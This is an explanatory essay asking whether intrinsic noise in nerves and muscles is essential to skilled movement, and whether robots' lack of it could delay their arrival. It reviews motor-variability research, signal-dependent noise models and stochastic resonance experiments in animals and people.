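# Does embodied intelligence depend on intrinsic noise, and does that affect when capable robots arrive?

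## What it would mean for embodied intelligence to depend on noise

Embodied intelligence is the ability to perceive, move and act competently through a body in the physical world. In people, even competent movement varies. Someone who reaches for the same cup a hundred times under the same conditions makes a hundred slightly different movements, with the hand rising a little higher on one reach or arriving a few hundredths of a second late on another. Movement scientists long treated these differences as an unwanted effect of noise in nerves and muscles, but some now think part of the variation is useful. If they are right, and if machines could not reproduce whatever makes it useful, capable robots might arrive later than forecasts of AI progress suggest.

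Practice reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them. *Modulating the Structure of Motor Variability for Skill Learning* describes an expert gymnast who, after decades of work on a fairly simple manoeuvre, still performs it a little differently each time. Major League pitchers also vary from throw to throw, according to *Perceptual-motor styles*, though their movements tend to be steadier than a novice's. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noticed that blacksmiths' hammers take a different path at each stroke. Later experiments, reviewed in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*, found that the motor system appears to reduce variation in the dimensions that matter for the task and leave it alone in the others. When someone reaches for the cup, the fingers have to meet the handle, but the elbow's route hardly matters. Some of the variation between reaches may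 therefore neither help nor hurt, and persist because correcting it would gain nothing.

*The Role of Variability in Motor Learning* (Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky, 2017) describes two interpretations of the remaining variability. In the older one, noise interferes with performance, and good control consists largely of reducing it. In the other, variability is how a learner searches. A novice who varies the reach finds out which versions work and repeats those, much as selection works on genetic variation. Dhawale and colleagues consider the two compatible, since variation that harms performance now may improve it later. Casartelli, Maronati and Cavallo (2023), in *From neural noise to co-adaptability*, also decline to call variability simply good or bad. They attribute part of the confusion to researchers in different fields using "variability", "fluctuations" and "noise" inconsistently.

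### Variability, noise and intrinsic noise

Variability is any difference between repeated responses to the same situation. Noise is the part of variability that comes from random fluctuations, and the rest has deterministic causes. For example, the brain's circuits start each reach in a slightly different state, and a circuit that is very sensitive to its starting state turns a small difference into a visibly different movement without any randomness. Dhawale and colleagues list other deterministic sources. A person who overshot a cup last time aims shorter this time, and changes in expected reward alter people's movements in predictable ways.

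Casartelli and colleagues include swings in motivation and concentration in "neurocognitive noise". By the definitions above, these swings are variability, but they are noise only if they are themselves random.

Random variation is hard to tell apart from variation that only looks random. A nerve cell's activity can match the statistics of a random process without being random. An efficiently coded message, such as a compressed computer file, looks random to anyone who does not know the code. Dhawale and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Churchland and colleagues recorded from neurons in the cortex while subjects prepared a reach and waited for a signal to move. Firing rates before the movement began accounted for up to half of the trial-to-trial variability in the speed of the reach, even for well-practised movements whose variability researchers had attributed mainly to the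 muscles. This result places much of the variation in the brain but does not show whether it was random, since firing rates could also differ because of what happened on the previous trial.

Intrinsic noise arises inside the organism, in ion channels, synapses, nerve cells and muscles, whereas the random arrival of photons at the eye is external noise. Casartelli and colleagues point out that a robot's motors, sensors and other parts also add variability to its movements, which engineers work constantly to reduce. Robots therefore do not lack noise in general.

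### How robots learn to move

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. For the cup, the observations might be camera images and the arm's current joint angles, and the action is usually a target position for the arm. In nearly all work on learning from human examples, according to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the policy emits a position between 5 and 50 times a second, and a fixed stack of faster control loops converts each position into motor force. The nervous system's final command to a muscle specifies effort rather than position, so it differs from the policy's output even without considering noise.

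Engineers obtain policies in two main ways. One is learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arm, and the robot learns to reproduce it. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as a regression problem. The engineer collects pairs of situations and expert actions, chooses a loss function that measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and adjusts the policy's parameters to minimise the total loss. The main problem is covariate shift. A small error moves the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, where the policy has little data to guide it, so the next error is likely to be larger.

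Reinforcement learning replaces the teacher with a score. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number that might be 1 for lifting the cup and −1 for knocking it over, and the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive moments, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A robot cannot learn from a score without trying actions whose score it does not yet know, so reinforcement learning needs some source of variation from the start. Trying unknown actions is also risky. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, gives this risk as one reason to copy an expert. Another is that copying does not require designing a reward.

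Trial and error on a physical arm is slow, and Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues note in *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) that failed attempts would destroy too many robots. Developers therefore commonly train the policy in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, and then move it to the real machine, where it tends to perform worse. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. Billard and colleagues attribute it to oversimplified models of the robot, conditions more varied than any model can capture, and physics software that gets contact forces and deformable surfaces wrong.

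### Three readings of "depends on noise"

The claim that skilled behaviour depends on noise can mean at least three things.

On the hardware reading, capable behaviour needs physical randomness in the material that produces it. The physiologists Denis and Raymond Noble take a position of this kind in *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI*. They write that water molecules buffet every particle in a living cell, while the atoms of a silicon crystal vibrate but do not wander, and that no quantity of random-number routines is likely to give a machine the same flexibility. If this held for movement, better software could not give a robot that flexibility. Molecular fluctuations would also have to affect movement at the scale of a hand. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thermal randomness matters to behaviour if chaos in the brain amplifies tiny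 disturbances at every scale. If some intermediate scale has no chaos, the disturbances average out below it.

The variability reading is the weaker claim that behaviour needs variation, which can come from any source. A learner who tries a slightly different grip each time will discover the better grips whether the differences come from jittering ion channels, dice or a computer program.

On the tolerance reading, capable behaviour only has to cope with noise that nobody can remove. Casartelli and colleagues discuss a study by Hadjiosif and Smith, which found that people hold objects with some force to spare, and that their grip is three times more sensitive to how much the load varies than to its average size. People grip a live fish more tightly than a book, for example. The skill lies in handling uncertainty, and the task would be easier without that uncertainty. Karelin, Nakajima and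 colleagues describe an early example from robotics in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added noise to simulations so that controllers evolved there would work on real robots. The noise was useful in training because the robots would face noise in the real world.

Two thought experiments distinguish the readings. Suppose an engineer could replace every random fluctuation in a person's nervous system with computed numbers of the same size and timing. The hardware reading predicts that the person's reaching would suffer, and the variability reading predicts no change. Now suppose the engineer removed the fluctuations without replacing them. The variability reading predicts that the person would learn more slowly or stop learning, while the tolerance reading predicts only that their reaching would become more accurate. Karelin and colleagues propose a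 similar criterion for machines, that randomness had no constructive role if removing it does not affect behaviour. Nobody can perform either experiment on a whole person, which is much of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

### The argument for delay

The case that noise will hold robots back has four steps.

1. Intrinsic noise does useful work in animals.
2. Skilled behaviour needs that work, and could not get the same result without the noise.
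3. Robots lack this noise and cannot cheaply replace it.
4. The lack is therefore a bottleneck, an obstacle whose removal would bring capable robots sooner and whose persistence would delay them whatever else improved.

The next four sections test premises 1 and 2, covering first the physical sources of noise and then the three functions researchers have proposed for it. The three sections after those test premise 3, and the section on what holds robots back tests premise 4.

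The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Robots might lack useful noise but be arriving slowly for another reason, such as a shortage of training data. In that case, supplying the noise would not make them arrive sooner.

A more serious weakness is that the premises are easiest to defend on different readings. Premise 2 is plausible on the variability reading, at least for learning, since a learner that never varies its behavior never finds anything better. But premise 3 is hard to defend on that reading, because any computer can produce pseudorandom numbers, which come from a deterministic program and pass statistical tests of randomness, with very little computation. Premise 3 has more force on the hardware reading, but premise 2 then becomes a strong claim about physics, that no substitute for molecular randomness would do. The tolerance reading doesn't support the argument,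 since it treats noise as doing nothing useful. To succeed, the argument has to use one reading throughout, and the hardware reading leads most directly to delay.

### Who has made the argument

Nobody appears to have argued all four steps in print. Noble and Noble (2025) again come closest, in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*. They argue that organisms harness chance at every level, and their model is the immune system, which responds to a new invader by sharply raising the mutation rate in one small region of its antibody genes and keeping the variants that fit. They think adding randomness to an otherwise deterministic algorithm will not be enough, because the system would also need the whole process of harnessing it. They expect such a system to be difficult, though not impossible, to build, and they offer the extension from antibodies to choices in the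 brain as speculation. Their subject is agency and responsibility, and they don't discuss motor skill or give a date. The immune example fits the variability reading at least as well as the hardware one, since it involves generating variants and keeping the ones that work.

Other authors defend single steps of the argument, usually for thought rather than movement. In the World Economic Forum's *Noise in the brain helps us think better* (2022), an Oxford research professor argues that a noisy brain can have ideas that a noiseless one cannot, by analogy with climate models that predict better once modellers add noise. Those models use random numbers as noise, so the analogy supports premise 1 and counts against premise 3. Mogi, in *Noise Robustness and Conscious Supremacy*, treats pervasive noise as a salient difference between brains and digital computers, but the ability discussed is conscious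 processing. Froese and Taguchi argued in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019) that nothing can mean anything to a system whose behaviour physics has fixed in advance, and that nature must therefore leave room for indeterminism. One referee agreed with them that this step was necessary but insufficient.

*Artifacts Are Not Noise* (2025), a study of brain recordings, makes the boldest claim about embodiment, that intrinsic noise is essential to understanding and digital AI is limited without it. The evidence is a correlation of 0.590 in raw recordings from ten people, compared with 0.195 after the usual removal of signals from the body. The study covered a single task, did not measure reaction time or accuracy, and could not establish causes. Signals from the body are also not random fluctuations, as the paper's title indicates, so a benefit from keeping them is little evidence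 about the role of noise.

Karelin and colleagues accept that lifelike intelligence may need indeterminism, but they argue that computers have it. Computers round off the numbers they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, and in a large language model thousands of parallel operations finish in no fixed order. Deep networks amplify the tiny discrepancies, so the same prompt can yield different answers even when developers have tried to prevent it. Karelin and colleagues conjecture that this variation helps the models. If they are right that it occurs, silicon is less orderly than the hardware reading assumes.

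Premise 4 has the fewest defenders, even among people who think robots should learn from biology. Zhang and Deng, who contrast a child's few years in one body with robot training on over a million recorded movements, want robots to borrow compliant limbs, fast vision, a predictor modelled on the cerebellum and reusable units of movement. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* names feedback, the mechanics of the body and modularity. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) lists self-generated activity, action and experience the organism gathers itself among the missing features. None of them makes noise a main proposal. Noise is also not one of the five design principles that Pezzulo and Levin (2026) draw from living systems in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They do think unreliable parts have made organisms more intelligent, because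 components that mutate and change force an organism to keep realigning them with its goals, but this is an argument for learning to tolerate noise.

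## Where noise in nerves and muscles comes from, and what it costs

To reach for a cup, a person has to see it, pass signals along a chain of nerve cells and contract the arm muscles. Random fluctuations enter at each stage. Some come from physics that no organism can avoid, and others from how small the working parts are.

### From the eye to the muscle

Light reaches the eye as separate photons that arrive at random moments. The number that a receptor cell catches in a short interval follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. If a patch of the cup's rim sends 10,000 photons on average, the count typically varies by 100, or 1%. In a dim kitchen the same patch might send only 100, so the count typically varies by 10, or 10%. A rim 3% brighter than the table behind it stands out in the first case but is hard to distinguish from the random variation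 in the second. Smell has the same limit, because odour molecules drift to their receptors at random.

The noise described so far is external. Intrinsic noise begins when the receptor turns light into an electrical signal and amplifies it, because the amplifying chemistry adds fluctuations. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later stage can recover information about the cup that the receptors did not pass on, even if that stage is free of noise.

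Most nerve cells communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that a cell fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Protein pores in the membrane, called ion channels, control that voltage by letting charged atoms through, and heat makes each pore open and shut at random. When the voltage is close to the threshold, a few pores can determine whether and when a spike occurs. Timing errors then accumulate as the spike travels down the axon, the fibre that carries it to other cells. In one simulation of an axon 0.2 micrometres wide, about as thin as many in the cerebellum, the random opening of channels alone made a spike's arrival time at the far end vary by milliseconds between trials.

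However, channel noise doesn't explain every failure in axons. Thin axons lost fewer than 3% of their spikes in the same kind of simulation, whereas experimenters have reported losses of 5% to 80% in much thicker ones. Those larger losses probably come from some mechanism that filters spikes, so they are a poor measure of noise.

At a synapse, the junction with the next cell, a spike triggers the release of transmitter molecules in packets of about 2,000. Some synapses in the brain release either one packet or none, and at small synapses the chance of release is typically low. Even when a synapse releases a packet, the next cell's response typically varies by more than a fifth of its average size. The packet may open at a different spot each time, the molecules spread differently, and the channels in the next cell's receptors also open and close at random. At many synapses, random processes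 like these could account for all of the variation.

Spikes also spread backwards into the dendrites, the branches that receive a cell's inputs, where they influence which synapses grow stronger. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* (Antic, Milicevic and Lytton, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers triggered spikes 10 to 33 times in each cell and watched its outermost branches. In more than a third of the cells, the spike seemed to reach a branch on some trials and fail on others, in no predictable order. These branches operate close to the point of failure, so a small difference in local conditions can decide whether a spike gets through. The failures are therefore good candidates for real randomness, but their unpredictability alone does not establish it.

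The command finally reaches the motor neurons, whose axons run to the muscles. A motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls form a motor unit, and each spike makes those fibres twitch. The twitches merge into a steady pull when spikes come quickly, but leave a ripple in the force when they come slowly. Irregular spike timing adds noise to that ripple. The ripple would appear even if the spikes were perfectly regular, though, so part of the variability in a muscle's force is not noise.

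### Small parts and averaging

Thin axons are noisier than thick ones because they have fewer ion channels, so random openings and closings average out less. If a stretch of membrane has N channels and each is open half the time, the number open at any moment typically differs from its average by a fraction 1/√N. That is 0.1% for a million channels and 10% for a hundred. The squid giant axon, which can be a millimetre wide, has so many channels that it behaves almost deterministically. Many axons in the human brain are several thousand times thinner.

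Thin fibres also have higher electrical resistance, so each open channel shifts the voltage further. In an axon narrower than about 0.3 micrometres, a single sodium channel opening by chance can set off a spike without any input. These spikes become exponentially more common as the axon narrows, and below about 0.08 to 0.10 micrometres they make it useless for signalling. The thinnest axons found across species are about that size. A similar calculation puts the minimum diameter of a cell body at about 3 micrometres. Noise therefore limits how much wiring can fit in a skull.

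Nervous systems compensate for noise mainly by averaging. Suppose 100 cells each send a signal of 10 with a typical error of 5. A cell that adds them up receives a signal of 1,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel: their variances add, so the typical total error is 5 × √100 = 50. The ratio of signal to noise rises from 2 to 20. With N inputs, the signal grows as N and the noise as √N, so doubling the precision takes four times as many cells.

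The cancellation only works if the errors are independent. If all 100 cells make the same error, the noise also grows to 500 and the gain vanishes. Weak correlation is nearly as damaging. When the errors of any two cells have a correlation ρ, the total noise is

5 × √(N(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.1 and N = 100 this comes to about 165, so the signal is only six times the noise. Adding more cells hardly helps, since the ratio cannot exceed 6.3. Correlated errors are common among neurons in higher brain areas, so a large population is less precise than its size suggests.

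The brain can also give more weight to its more reliable inputs. If vision locates the cup with a typical error of 1 centimetre and touch with a typical error of 2, the best estimate gives vision a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. Its typical error is 0.9 centimetres, smaller than that of either sense alone. People in experiments combine their senses in roughly this way.

### Noise that grows with the command

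Muscle noise that grows with force matters more for movement than any constant jitter. Jones and colleagues measured this signal-dependent noise in five people trying to hold a steady force, and found a standard deviation of 2.34% at maximum effort that fell almost in proportion to the force. Noise grows more slowly in a single cell firing at random, because its variance is proportional to its firing rate, so four times the signal brings only twice the noise.

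A possible reason for the proportion appears in the work of Harris, in *Biomimetics and Proportional Noise in Motor Control* (2008). He modelled a muscle as a set of noisy units that are each either on or off, and asked which arrangement would produce the most levels of force that an observer could reliably tell apart. The answer is many weak units that switch on first and a few strong ones that switch on later, which is the order in which real muscles recruit their units. Proportional noise follows from that arrangement. The number of units it needs is

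N = (F / 2K²) × ln(R)

where K is the noise as a fraction of the force, R is the ratio of the strongest force to the weakest, and F is the variance of a unit's spike count divided by its mean. With a thousandfold range and units that fire as irregularly as a Poisson process (F = 1), 1,000 units bring the noise down to about 6% of the force. Getting to 3% takes 4,000.

In 1998 Harris and the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert had proposed that people move in whatever way limits the harm from this noise. Their minimum-variance model assumes that the noise in a command u has a standard deviation of k|u|, and the best sequence of commands is the one that makes the hand's final position vary least. A simplified case shows why this favors smooth movements. If a reach needs a total push of 10, and a push has the same effect whenever it comes, one push of 10 adds a variance of 100k². Two pushes of 5 add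 25k² each, or 50k² in all, so spreading the effort cuts the typical error by 29%. If the noise were the same size for every command, a second push would only add more noise, and the best plan would be to accelerate as hard as possible and then brake.

In a realistic model of the arm, the least variable reach has the same smooth, bell-shaped speed curve as people's reaches. The model also reproduces Fitts's law, by which a movement takes longer when its target is farther away or smaller, and people's tendency to slow down when drawing tight curves. Earlier theories assumed that the brain minimises jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, without explaining why it would. By contrast, the nervous system can directly observe when the hand misses the cup.

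The weak point is the source of the noise. *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* (Nagamori, Laine and colleagues, 2021) describes a more realistic simulation of a shin muscle with 200 motor units, in which twitches merge as they do in real muscle and pull on an elastic tendon. Irregular spike timing and unmerged twitches then produced too little variation to explain most of what experimenters measure. The simulation also did not reproduce the steady growth of noise with force, because stronger commands merge the twitches more completely. Nagamori and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the way the nervous system controls force, and point out that it changes with visual feedback and physical activity.

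Their evidence is a simulation, but it agrees with recordings by Churchland and colleagues, who traced much of the variation in reaching speed to the brain. The minimum-variance model could still hold after the correction, since it requires only that larger commands have more variable results. But the correction casts doubt on the idea that muscles impose a fixed amount of noise to which the brain must adapt.

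The model is not a reason to make robots noisy. Harris argues that copying human smoothness into a robot is only cosmetic unless the noise in the robot's own commands grows in proportion to their size. If the noise were constant, accelerating and braking hard would probably be more accurate. He makes an exception for machines built from random, neuron-like silicon parts, which would have the same problem as muscles and benefit from the same solution.

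### The price of precision

Precision takes energy, weight and time. A fly's photoreceptors use about 10% of the energy it burns at rest, and the optics of its eyes make up more than 20% of the load it carries in flight. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass and uses 20% of the body's calories.

A mammal's brain can save energy by tolerating more noise. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) compared food-restricted mice with controls. Cells in the visual cortex of the food-restricted mice had weaker synaptic currents, which cut the energy used at synapses by 29%. The cells compensated by becoming easier to excite, so they fired about as often as before. But their responses to the same image varied more, their tuning to the angle of a line broadened by 32%, and the mice became worse at fine visual discrimination.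 The mice were all male, and the group's follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, reports that the effect differs between the sexes.

The other way to reduce noise is to take more time. A receptor that collects photons for four times as long halves its relative error, but it signals the cup's position later. Motor neurons have a similar tradeoff. They fire more regularly than a Poisson process, so a muscle needs fewer units, but according to Harris this regularity also makes the neurons respond more slowly.

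### How much of the variation is random

For decades neuroscientists treated most trial-to-trial variation in the cortex as noise. Quanta Magazine's *‘Noise’ in the Brain Encodes Surprisingly Important Signals* describes how that view changed, largely because of work at University College London that Carsen Stringer and colleagues published in 2019. In nine sessions with six mice, they recorded an average of 11,262 visual cortex cells at once, using a protein that glows when a cell is active. The mice could run on a floating ball, mostly in darkness, while a camera filmed their faces.

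Stringer's team divided the cells into two groups and looked for patterns of activity that the groups shared. If a pattern in one group predicts the other group's activity at times not used to find it, noise arising separately in each cell cannot be its cause. Across the 128 strongest patterns, 67% of the variance passed this test. Movements of the face predicted 31% of that variance, or 21% of the total. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movements predicted only about half as much. When the mice saw pictures, the cells' responses overlapped with the movement signals in only one dimension of the population's activity, so the supposed noise barely interfered with vision.

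The neuroscientist David McCormick responded to the findings by suggesting to Quanta Magazine that "maybe the brain isn't noisy", but the experiment does not fully support that. The microscope imaged each cell only every 0.4 seconds, too slowly to detect millisecond jitter, and a random fluctuation that reached many cells together would have passed the test. Most of the evidence also comes from rodents.

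Other experiments have nonetheless found that movement explained activity that seemed to have another cause. In *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) found that a mouse's small bodily reactions to each sound precisely predict how the sound activates its visual cells. In *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas*, 47% of recorded cells were active together with fidgets.

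Recent studies have measured how much of the variability in neural activity researchers can explain. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) combined the image on the screen, the animal's behaviour and the state of its brain rhythms to explain 27% of the variability of single cells in mouse visual cortex and 53% of the variability of the population average. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* (2025) predicted about 33% of the variability in a frontal area on average, and over 85% in some cells. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) could explain little of the variability of single cells from the task the mice were doing, and suggests that movements the task did not require may explain some of the rest. The unexplained share tends to shrink as researchers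 measure more of what the animal is doing, so it is not the same as the random share.

Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, divide the variation differently, separating changes in a cell's underlying firing rate from the irregularity of its spikes at any given rate. In eight inhibitory cells from five mice, irregular firing made up about 26% of the total variation, and an independent estimate from the cells' membrane voltage gave 27%. They then scored the irregularity of cells in monkeys on a scale where 0 is perfectly regular firing and 1 is a Poisson process. The average was 1.22 in a visual area, 0.68 in an area that links vision to action, and 0.51 in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Their network models indicate that irregularity depends partly on how cells connect, so it isn't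 a pure measure of physical noise. The 26% isn't an upper limit on noise either, since random synaptic release could also change the firing rate.

Movement cannot explain all of the remaining variability. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* (2025) analysed 154 cells from anaesthetised, paralysed cats that were shown the same short films repeatedly. Responses still differed between showings, slightly in some cells and greatly in others. The study examined slow changes in the state of the cortex as one source, which may or may not be random.

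A network can also produce irregular activity without any randomness, if it is chaotic. For example, suppose a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.400 and from 0.401, the results are 0.520 and 0.512 after three steps, but 0.298 and 0.997 after ten. Every step follows a fixed rule, but the outcome would look random to anyone who knew the starting point to only two decimal places. Cortical cells can behave similarly when they receive strong excitation and inhibition that nearly cancel, because small differences then determine when each cell fires, and each spike alters the inputs of thousands of other cells.

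In a chaotic network, it is hard even to define how much of the variation is random. One ion channel opening by chance might start the variation, but the eventual size of the variation depends much more on the network, and a small deterministic disturbance would grow just as large. Experiments in which people combine two senses are similarly ambiguous. People's errors in these experiments are about as large as independent noise in each sense would produce, which suggests that noise causes most of them, but independent variation of any origin would produce the same errors.

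This evidence supports the default view that noise is mainly a drawback of components that are small, fast and use little energy. Animals use a lot of energy to reduce noise at the eye, average it away where they can, and tolerate more of it when energy is short. In *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, Feng and Du (2026) instead argue that noise and chaos are among the brain's greatest strengths, and credit them with robustness and creativity. They mostly assert these benefits without testing them, and their examples mix random noise with differences between cells, which are not noise. But one benefit they list, better detection of weak signals, has direct experimental support.

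## Stochastic resonance: when noise helps detect a weak signal

Some detectors, including nerve cells, respond only when their input exceeds a threshold. A signal too weak to bring a cell's voltage to the threshold produces no spike on its own. If the voltage also fluctuates at random, the signal and a fluctuation together will sometimes push it over the threshold, so the cell spikes more often when the signal is present than when it is absent.

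Stochastic resonance is an improvement in detecting or transmitting a signal that is greatest at a non-zero level of noise. It requires a nonlinear detector, whose output is not proportional to its input. The simplest example is a threshold. For a single detector, the signal must also be too weak to cross the threshold alone. With too little noise the signal stays below the threshold, and with too much the detector fires constantly whether or not there is a signal.

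The physicist Roberto Benzi introduced the term in 1980 for a still-disputed theory of the ice ages, in which random disturbances to the climate amplify the effect of a weak, regular variation in the Earth's orbit. Researchers have since broadened it to cover lasers, electronic circuits and nerve cells, as well as signals that do not repeat (McDonnell and Abbott, 2009, *What Is Stochastic Resonance*).

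### One detector, with numbers

Suppose a detector in the eye fires when its input exceeds 1, and the dim rim of a cup adds 0.6. Without noise the detector never fires, so it cannot distinguish a rim from an empty table. Now add Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, with an average of zero and a spread (standard deviation) of s. The noise has to exceed 0.4 to trigger the detector when the rim is there, and 1 when it is not. If Q(z) is the chance that Gaussian noise exceeds z times its spread, the difference between the two firing probabilities is

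gap = Q(0.4/s) − Q(1/s)

A gap of 0 means the detector's response carries no information about the rim, and a gap of 1 means it identifies the rim every time.

| Spread of noise, s | Fires with rim | Fires without rim | Gap, threshold 1 | Gap, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | almost 0 | 0.00003 | 0.997 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
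| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

With the threshold at 1, the gap peaks when the noise spread s is about 0.68. Even then, a single response is poor evidence, but many responses together are better. In 100 responses at a spread of 0.7, the detector fires about 28 times with the rim and 8 times without it. These counts typically vary by about 5 and 3, respectively, so they rarely overlap. A nervous system could collect the 100 responses from one cell over time, or from 100 cells with independent noise.

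The best amount of noise depends on the signal. It is about 0.46 for a signal of 0.9 and about 0.85 for a signal of 0.3, so no fixed amount can be ideal for everything an animal needs to detect.

The last column of the table shows the result of lowering the threshold to 0.3. Without noise, the detector then fires only when the rim is there, and always when it is, so any noise makes it worse. Lowering the threshold helps even if the noise is unavoidable. At a spread of 0.7, it raises the gap from 0.21 to 0.33. Where the threshold can be adjusted, adjusting it is therefore better than adding noise.

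Tougaard, a critic whom McDonnell and Abbott discuss, argued on similar grounds that stochastic resonance is a suboptimal way to detect anything. Noise adds no information about the cup, but it lets through some of the information in the input that the threshold would otherwise discard. McDonnell and Abbott accept that noise cannot make an undetectable signal detectable, but they doubt that evolution could always build the ideal detector. For example, a cell whose threshold was very close to its resting voltage would fire whenever a few ion channels opened by chance. If such constraints fix the threshold and the noise is there anyway, an animal may do best by using the noise.

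### Experiments that add noise

According to the Center for Neurodynamics' *Stochastic Resonance*, the first demonstration in an animal was in crayfish, which sense water movements with fine hairs on the tail fan. In 1993, Douglass and colleagues moved a piece of the tail fan gently back and forth 55.2 times a second, added random motion of varying strength, and recorded spikes from 11 cells. The rhythm stood out most clearly from the background at a middle level of noise. The experimenters added the noise themselves and measured single cells, so the result does not show that noise helps a crayfish notice weak movements.

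A similar experiment tested 14 cells in 12 crickets, which sense the air currents that predators make. Added noise improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 600%. But when the air current was strong enough to trigger spikes on its own, added noise always reduced the information the spikes carried.

Paddlefish provided the first evidence that added noise changes feeding. These fish hunt in muddy rivers, using tens of thousands of receptors on a long, flat snout to pick up the electric fields of water fleas. For *Use of behavioural stochastic resonance by paddlefish for feeding* (1999), Russell, Wilkens and Moss filmed four young fish in infrared light while a stream carried water fleas past them. They alternated eight-minute periods with and without noise, which they made by passing random electric currents through the water. Assistants who did not know the design then measured the positions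 of 4,891 strikes.

Without added noise, the fish caught about 95% of their prey within 40 millimetres. At about 0.5 microvolts per centimetre of noise, their strikes spread farther above and below the snout, with a vertical variance roughly 1.6 times the value without noise. At 5 to 20 microvolts per centimetre the fish struck only at nearby prey, and at 50 they almost stopped feeding. Stochastic resonance predicts this rise and fall. General arousal is an unlikely explanation, because the fish did not startle or turn around more often when the noise came on.

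But a wider spread of strikes did not clearly lead to more food. Two of the fish caught about 50% more water fleas per minute while the other two caught the same number as before, and the change across the group was not statistically significant. Even doubling a fish's sensitivity would let it detect a water flea only about 26% farther away, because the flea's electric field weakens roughly with the cube of distance.

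Russell and colleagues added the noise themselves, but they also looked for a natural source. An enclosure of 200 water fleas produced irregular electric signals that an electrode detected 5 centimetres away, so a fish feeding in a swarm would encounter noise from its prey. That noise is external to the fish, and the experiment did not test whether it improves hunting. Russell and colleagues nevertheless concluded that stochastic resonance in the senses is an evolutionary adaptation, but four fish with mixed capture results are too little evidence for that.

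In people, the best-known application is to balance. Feeling in the feet declines with age, and random vibration might lift faint changes of pressure above the threshold of receptors in the sole. In *Vibrating insoles and balance control in elderly people* (2003), 27 young and elderly participants stood still on gel insoles that vibrated randomly. The vibration reduced seven of eight measures of sway in the young participants and all eight in the elderly, who improved more than the young on two measures. Again, the experimenters supplied the noise. The result fits stochastic resonance but doesn't establish it, because comparing vibration with no vibration can't show that the benefit peaks at a middle level of noise.

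Later studies of insoles had more mixed results. Vibration at 70% of the weakest level that a person could feel also reduced sway, and improved performance on a test of standing up and walking. For walking alone, *The Effect of Human Settlement Pedestrian Environment on Gait of Older People* describes two studies in which healthy older people's speed barely changed (1.229 metres a second without vibration and 1.246 with it), and others in which it rose from 1.25 to 1.32 metres a second. Trotman, Hurkat and colleagues (2026), in *The Immediate Effects of Vibrotexture Shoe Insoles on Quiet Standing Balance*, found no improvement over plain insoles in 30 healthy young adults. Their study did not test stochastic resonance, though, because the wearers could feel the vibration and it followed the direction of their sway.

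In *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance* (Rowe and van Boxtel, 2025), 22 observers tried to identify faint letters on a screen, chosen from C, B, H, O, E and U. The experimenters first adjusted the brightness until each person was right about 70% of the time without noise, then added random flicker to the pixels at six strengths. They also made consonants four times as common as vowels, or the reverse, and told the observers which were more common. An answer counted as correct if it was in the right category, consonant or vowel, even if it was the wrong letter.

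Accuracy rose from 73.6% without noise to between 84.7% and 86.5% at three middle noise levels, and fell to chance at the highest. These percentages are hard to interpret because someone who always named a letter from the common category would have scored 80% without looking. A better measure is d′, which estimates how well people distinguish the two categories regardless of any preference for one answer. It rose from 1.0 to 2.1. Accuracy on the rare letters rose from 46.6% to about 74%, so the observers also became less inclined to give the common answer.

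This is good evidence that noise can help people see, although Rowe and van Boxtel excluded six people who had shown no bias towards the common letters. The noise was on the screen, and the experimenters had deliberately made the letters faint. Turning up the brightness would have helped too, since people scored almost perfectly in an easier practice round.

Results for hearing are less consistent, as the title of *Inconsistent effects of stochastic resonance on human auditory processing* indicates. In one experiment, four people with normal hearing detected a tone best when the noise was 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the tone.

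### Whether an animal's own noise does the same work

In each of these experiments the noise came from outside the animal. McDonnell and Abbott point out that such results show only that sensory cells respond nonlinearly, and that nobody has established whether neurons use noise they generate themselves. *Stochastic Resonance in Organic Electronic Devices* also describes the question as unresolved. Nobody appears to have tested whether an animal's behaviour suffers when its internal noise is reduced and everything else is left unchanged.

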